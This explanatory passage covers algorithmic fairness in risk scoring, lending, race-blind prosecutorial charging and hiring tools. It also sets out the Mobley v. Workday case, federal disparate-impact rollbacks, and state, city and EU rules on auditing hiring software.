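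Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates is to set a threshold of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but only this order fits its conclusion.) Equalising detention rates would take almost the same thresholds.

The court would then jail white defendants with a risk of 20 percent, although by its own standard jailing them does more harm than good. It would also release Black defendants with a risk of 28 percent. Those defendants would benefit, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that victims of violence usually know their attackers, so other Black residents would suffer much of the extra crime.

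This argument assumes that arrests measure risk equally well for both groups. If arrests overstated Black defendants' risk by about a quarter, a measured risk of 31 percent would mean a true risk of 25 percent, and the higher threshold for Black defendants would be right. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai defend fairness constraints on similar grounds. But Fogliato and colleagues' data on arrests for violence suggest a bias in the opposite direction, and overstating Black defendants' risk would not justify the lower threshold for white defendants.

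A developer could also equalise false positive rates by making the score worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the scores of low-risk and high-risk Black defendants with their average, which moved more people below the detention threshold. The false positive rates matched only when the score's AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, little better than a coin toss. Which Black defendants the court still detained would then depend more on luck than on how dangerous they were.

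Diabetes screening is a clearer example because the same patient bears the downsides and gets the benefits. Testing everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 percent would cover 81 percent of Asian Americans and 69 percent of white Americans. To test 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2 percent for Asian patients and lower it to 1 percent for white patients. They would then miss some Asian patients who need a test and give white patients tests they don't need. Hiding race does similar harm. If doctors used a race-blind score with a threshold of 1.5 percent, they would in effect test Asian patients only when their actual risk was at least 3 percent, and white patients when theirs was at least 1 percent.

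Corbett-Davies and colleagues also examine a stricter rule, which forbids race from affecting a decision even indirectly, for example through its effect on schooling and therefore on test scores. Under mild assumptions, a college can comply only by giving every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of ability.

### When more approvals hurt the people approved

An approval can also harm the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans raise borrowers' credit scores if they repay and lower them if they default. The average change in a group's score is:

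Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in their scores afterwards.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 70 percent chance and 50 have a 50 percent chance. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100, so on average a loan raises the scores of the first 20 by 35 points, raises those of the next 30 by 5 and lowers those of the last 50 by 25. The bank earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default, so it can expect a profit only from lending to the first 20.

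| Share of the group with a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's choice) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

A moderate push for equality helps this group. Above 56 percent, the group does worse than it would have if the bank had simply maximised profit, and above 84 percent its average score falls. Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal approval rates lowers the disadvantaged group's average score when:

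- the bank would approve a larger share of the other group if left alone;
- approving the disadvantaged group at that higher rate would lower its average score;
- the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

The last condition matters because the bank still wants to maximise profit. If the group is small, raising its approval rate costs the bank less than turning away good customers from the larger group.

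Another common rule requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Neither rule is always safer. This one can do harm in the same way, but it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. That happens if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's, even though it approves a smaller share of the group overall.

Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group, because it then lends the group too little. They propose instead choosing the approval rate that most improves the group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that rate would be 50 percent if the bank could afford it. To use this method, an institution has to know how its decisions affect people, which few employers or courts measure. The basic model also assumes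 that a rejection does no harm, so it fits loans better than bail, where a few days in jail can make someone lose a job.

Fairer lending decisions can also benefit both lenders and applicants in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when this happens. One type of rule tries to help whichever group is worse off and never lowers either group's approval rate. Giving this goal enough weight also benefits the lender if approving borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group makes them less costly in future than rejecting them would. Another type tries to make the groups equal and may approve fewer people from the advantaged group, so the lender benefits only if its gain from one group exceeds its loss from the other.

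But a lender's predictions can become more accurate because its customers are worse off. A borrower with a 60 percent chance of repaying is hard to classify. If that person defaults and the chance drops to 20 percent, the lender can reject the next application with more confidence. Valdrighi and colleagues warn against judging a policy's effect on applicants by its later accuracy. Both papers use models of lending, so they show what can happen but not how often.

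### Race-blind charging in California

Hiding race from a person is different from hiding it from a model, because a model uses race only as far as it helps predict the target, while a prejudiced person may give it more weight than that. In Avery and colleagues' hiring experiment, evaluators stopped scoring women lower than men when names were hidden.

A 2022 California law applies this idea to prosecutors, who must make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. At least half of the state's 58 counties prepare these reports with a free program called bc2, which handled at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program uses a language model to find and replace racial cues, including some that the law doesn't mention, such as addresses, neighbourhoods and hairstyles. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), who developed bc2, tested it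 in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*.

The researchers requested police reports from across the country and received 4,879. They ran bc2 on 1,067 of the longer ones and used a stronger language model to look for anything bc2 had missed, with a sample of human checks to correct that model's errors. A report counted as a failure if bc2 missed even one word. The researchers found that 3.3 percent of reports still contained something the law says to remove, and 6.7 percent contained something bc2 was supposed to remove. An earlier version had failed on 30 percent, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers found and fixed these errors using the same reports, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new ones.

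They then tested whether the remaining text gives race away. A language model rated 1,445 reports for clues such as names, places, clothing and ways of speaking, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. The AUC here is the chance that the model correctly ranks a white and a non-white person from the same county:

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
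| Full report | 0.82 |
| Report without the cues the law covers | 0.70 |
| Report without the cues bc2 targets | 0.63 |
| Basic facts such as the alleged offence | 0.53 |

The legal minimum removes about two-fifths of the racial information beyond the basic facts, and bc2's longer list removes about two-thirds. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add location to its list. The researchers calculated these figures by dropping the ratings for each type of clue, which assumes perfect redaction. Experienced local prosecutors may be better or worse than the model at guessing race.

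The study can't show whether race-blind review makes charging fairer, because it contains no charging decisions. Earlier studies differ on how much racial bias there is in charging, so there may be little to remove. The review also can't correct a biased arrest or a one-sided police report. Walia and colleagues say that prosecutors in a county where most arrested people are Black might assume that every suspect is Black and treat them all more harshly. The researchers have finished a randomised trial of how race-blind review affects charging, which should provide much better evidence.

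### Predicting something closer to the real aim

The best evidence for changing what a model predicts comes from healthcare, where a model that predicted spending underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting illness instead addresses the cause of the error, and doesn't require a hospital to choose between accuracy and fairness.

Other settings have no measure as good as a medical record. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that courts predict arrests for violence, which they think depend less on police discretion than arrests for minor drug offences. This leaves less data, since violent arrests are rarer. In Broward County, fewer than half as many defendants were rearrested for violence as for any offence. Predicting violent arrests reduces one bias but may add another, because these arrests may understate Black defendants' relative risk.

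Employers could predict how well people do the job instead of whether a recruiter liked them, but they would have to wait for the results and measure performance fairly. A manager's rating can be as biased as a recruiter's choice. In child protection, recording a child's injuries depends less on officials' judgment than removing the child from home does, but serious injuries are rare and doctors don't see all of them.

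### Finding the missing outcomes

Arnold and colleagues' method fills in missing bail outcomes using a few averages, such as the overall misconduct rate and how misconduct varies with race and each input. The researchers estimated these by comparing lenient and strict judges, so they didn't need to know how each jailed defendant would have behaved. Better data improved the predictions, but closing the racial gap required adjusting the inputs. Without that adjustment, the conventional model recommended release 5 percent less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

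The method is easy to use where an institution already assigns cases more or less at random. Arnold and colleagues say researchers use such assignments to study lending, medical diagnosis and foster care. Elsewhere, someone has to create the missing data. The hiring model with a bonus for uncertainty did this by choosing unfamiliar applicants to interview, though the estimated share of its interviewees who were hired was somewhat lower than the conventional model's. An unsuccessful interview does little harm, but a court that released defendants by coin toss to improve its data would risk public safety and people's liberty.

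### Choosing among equally accurate models

A prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate solutions, according to *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 article by Emily Black and colleagues that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. A developer can therefore train many versions of a model with different inputs or settings, keep those that predict about equally well, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

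This can work because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose each of two models wrongly rejects 20 good applicants. If 15 of the 20 are Black under one model and 10 under the other, the employer can choose the second without losing any accuracy.

The ACLU's audit of Allegheny County's child-protection tool found that removing the permanent flags for things like past jail stays barely reduced accuracy, but narrowed the racial gap among large households only slightly. The auditors tried only a few alternatives, so a wider search might have done better.

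Computing time is usually a minor expense. A bigger obstacle is that the developer needs to know or estimate people's race to measure the gap, even if the final model never uses it. The measured gap can also be wrong by chance. With 500 people in each group and a selection rate of around 30 percent, it can be off by 6 points, so the version that looks fairest may not be. Developers should therefore check their choice on new data.

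Examples of organisations fixing a biased tool are rare. Narayanan lists Amazon's withdrawal of its recruiting model, changes to a British police risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas, and Meta's correction of its ad delivery. Meta's correction made audiences more balanced but reduced the ads' reach. Narayanan also argues that fairness measures should prompt an investigation and never serve as targets.

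Searching for a fairer version makes sense only if the tool predicts something useful. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a product that scores video interviews. The same video got a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An employer would do better to stop using such a tool than to adjust it until every group had the same average score.

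## Who is liable for a biased tool, and what does the law now require?

An American employer is liable for unlawful discrimination in hiring whether a person or a program turns the applicant away. It is less clear when the company that supplied the program is also liable. A federal judge ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that a supplier can be liable, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The case rests on disparate impact, which federal agencies have stopped enforcing. Some states and New York City have their own rules for hiring tools, and the European Union has postponed its rules until December 2027.

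### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its software and getting none. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to the program without any question about race.

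Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint against Workday in January 2024, partly because one man's rejections could not show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024).

After Mobley added more detail, Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed in July 2024. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, but could be the employers' agent if they had delegated screening and rejecting applicants to it. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes Lin's reasoning that companies could otherwise "escape liability for hiring decisions" by handing them to AI. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate,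 because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling means that a vendor can be liable but does not decide whether Workday is.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a collective action on the age claim. Applicants aged 40 and over who have used Workday's platform since September 2020 can opt in. Workday objected that this could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," as quoted in the Jewish Council for the Aging's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. The standard for provisional certification is low, and after both sides have exchanged evidence, the court looks more closely at whether the members' cases are similar.

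Lin made several more rulings in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing, an employment lawyer, calls Workday's contrary argument weak. But two federal appeals courts have accepted it in other cases, so it could still succeed on appeal. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately.
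- Also in March, Lin dismissed a disability claim from an applicant with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how software could detect either. The amended version said that tools can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave, and in June Lin let it proceed.
- In June, Lin allowed claims under California law from applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that a vendor is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so applicants need not first prove a case against the employer.

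The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The case concerns three features that two companies built with different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people in the collective. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that used a feature or the nearly 500 that did not.

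Comparing employers with and without the tool is a sensible way to look for its effect, but these accounts can't measure it, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Measuring the effect would require comparing success rates by age or race at both kinds of employer. Workday's point about who was scored is stronger, since an applicant whom the software never assessed has no claim that it discriminated.

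### How an applicant proves disparate impact

An applicant must first identify a practice and show that it selects members of a protected group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. Age claims are harder to win, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

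The four-fifths rule is a rough check for the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. These are three invented employers:

| Applicants | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio of rates | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Black, 60 white | 12 (30%) | 24 (40%) | 0.75 | Easily |
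| 400 Black, 600 white | 120 (30%) | 240 (40%) | 0.75 | Very unlikely |
| 4,000 Black, 6,000 white | 1,480 (37%) | 2,400 (40%) | 0.93 | Very unlikely |

The first two employers fail the rule, because 30 ÷ 40 is below 0.8. Courts also ask whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. The second employer selected 36 percent of all its applicants, so the standard error of the gap is:

√[0.36 × 0.64 × (1/400 + 1/600)] = 0.031

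The gap of 0.10 is 3.2 standard errors, and courts usually treat gaps above about two as significant. At the first employer, the same gap is only one standard error. The third employer passes the four-fifths rule although its gap is almost certainly real, so passing does not protect an employer from a lawsuit. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so the rule has limited relevance to the Workday collective.

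Rejected applicants would need to know how many people in each group applied for a job, how many passed and whether the employer had the tool switched on, but they rarely have any of this information. Employers and vendors hold those records, if anyone does. Workday says the data it handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The company has also tested its tools for bias, but in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Companies might test less if they had to give the results to their opponents, but the ruling keeps some of the most useful evidence from applicants. Allegheny County similarly withholds its child-protection scores from parents.

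### What federal agencies have dropped

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. A year earlier, the EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory of vendor liability. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 now prioritizes disparate treatment (Arnall Golden Gregory, *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*).

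The EEOC has also been withdrawing the documents that employers used to check their own hiring practices. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). That guidance matters for race because policing affects who has a record. The same month, the EEOC asked the White House to review a plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The EEOC's published agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the Guidelines' rules for employers on keeping the data needed to compare selection rates.

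On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) says the agency had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not show how a screening tool treated people, but they could help identify employers worth investigating.

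Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, in 1991, and none of these changes repeals it. According to the EEOC's 2026 regulatory plan, the agency can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so withdrawing guidance does not change the statute. Private plaintiffs must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can sue even if the agency does nothing. Lin certified the age collective three weeks after Trump's order.

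Applicants are still worse off without the EEOC's help, because the agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, whereas a private plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss first. The Justice Department has also concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*, which nevertheless advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. If the courts held that disparate-impact liability itself is unconstitutional, private disparate-impact claims under Title VII would fail too.

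### Correcting a tool without breaking the law

The second employer in the table could reach a ratio of 0.8 by selecting eight more Black applicants. The simplest way would be to lower the threshold for Black applicants, but that would be disparate treatment, and since 1991 Title VII has explicitly banned different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have defended only with strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

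A developer therefore takes less legal risk by changing a model before anyone applies, for example by removing an input that widens the racial gap but barely improves predictions. The finished model then applies the same rule to everyone. Arnold and colleagues' method of adjusting inputs is riskier, and Li and colleagues' first hiring model with an uncertainty bonus is riskier still, because it used each applicant's race and sex.

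The EEOC has made such corrections riskier by rescinding its 1979 guidelines, which let employers take some race- or sex-conscious steps when their own analysis found a potential disparate impact. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) says employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

The Justice Department (2026) went further in a challenge to Colorado's original AI law, arguing that it is unconstitutional to make companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The second objection is stronger, because the exemption could protect a tool that treats individuals differently by race. Companies can reduce disparate impact without doing that, for example by removing a useless input.

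### State and city rules

| Place | In force | Main rule for hiring tools | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Yearly independent audit by race and sex, with published results and notice to applicants | City |
| California | October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated tools; employers keep records for four years | State and applicants |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Ban on AI that has a discriminatory effect or uses postcodes as a proxy; notice to applicants | State and applicants |
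| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice, explanation and human review | State attorney general |

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main American test of compulsory audits. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. It does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

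Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the others may have been obeying the law, which covers only tools that largely determine a decision and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

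The fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but they deter little if the city doesn't look for violations. The responsible agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

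Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, which required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the suit, and the state replaced the law in May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

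Under Colorado's replacement law, an employer must explain a tool's role within 30 days of rejecting someone. Applicants can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). That review may achieve little if reviewers defer to the tool, as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible.

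The Colorado law also sets out how to divide fault between vendors and employers when an applicant sues under existing discrimination law. It voids any contract clause that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a tool, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor therefore can't use its standard contract to pass all of that risk to its customers.

California and Illinois come closer to regulating results. California's rules also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to its defence. Since many vendors have their headquarters in California, Lin's June ruling could give applicants across the country a claim under California law, even if federal disparate-impact law weakens. Connecticut took the narrower step in October 2026 of barring employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

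### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act treats software for filtering applications, evaluating candidates and targeting job ads as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document how the software works, keep its accuracy at an appropriate level and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the software and must tell applicants that it is in use. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

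These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027. Monitaur, a compliance company, urges its customers to use the extra 16 months to prepare. Since February 2025, the EU has banned most software that infers emotions at work, and the European Commission says the ban covers recruitment.

Unlike New York's law, the Act lets developers of hiring tools certify their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to see the results. It also differs in allowing them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. American developers have no similar assurance that their attempts to correct bias are lawful.

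### Do compulsory audits help?

The best argument for compulsory audits is that they produce the selection rates applicants can't get on their own. Programs are also easier to audit than recruiters, and an audit could find a problem before thousands of people apply. Mobley's case, by contrast, has taken almost four years without a ruling on whether the tools discriminate.

Opponents object to the cost and to different rules in every state. They also fear that employers will respond to a bad ratio by quietly favouring some groups, which is the disparate treatment the law forbids. Cost is the weaker objection for a widely used product, because one vendor can spread the cost over hundreds of customers. The risk of disparate treatment is real but depends on how developers close a gap, and a rule could require them to look for race-neutral changes first.

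A more serious worry is that passing an audit will make a bad tool look respectable. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have selection ratios close to 1 every year. New York's audit would not reveal that the program was useless, because the law doesn't require auditors to check whether scores predict good work. Similarly, Meta could meet its settlement targets for housing ads even if fewer people saw the ads.

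An audit can also miss discrimination in individual jobs, because New York lets auditors pool data from several employers. In Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, pooling hid gaps in individual jobs. Testing each job separately would reveal more of these gaps, though jobs with few applicants would produce many false alarms. An employer with too few applicants for a reliable comparison could combine several years of data for the same job, and check whether people who scored higher later did the job better.
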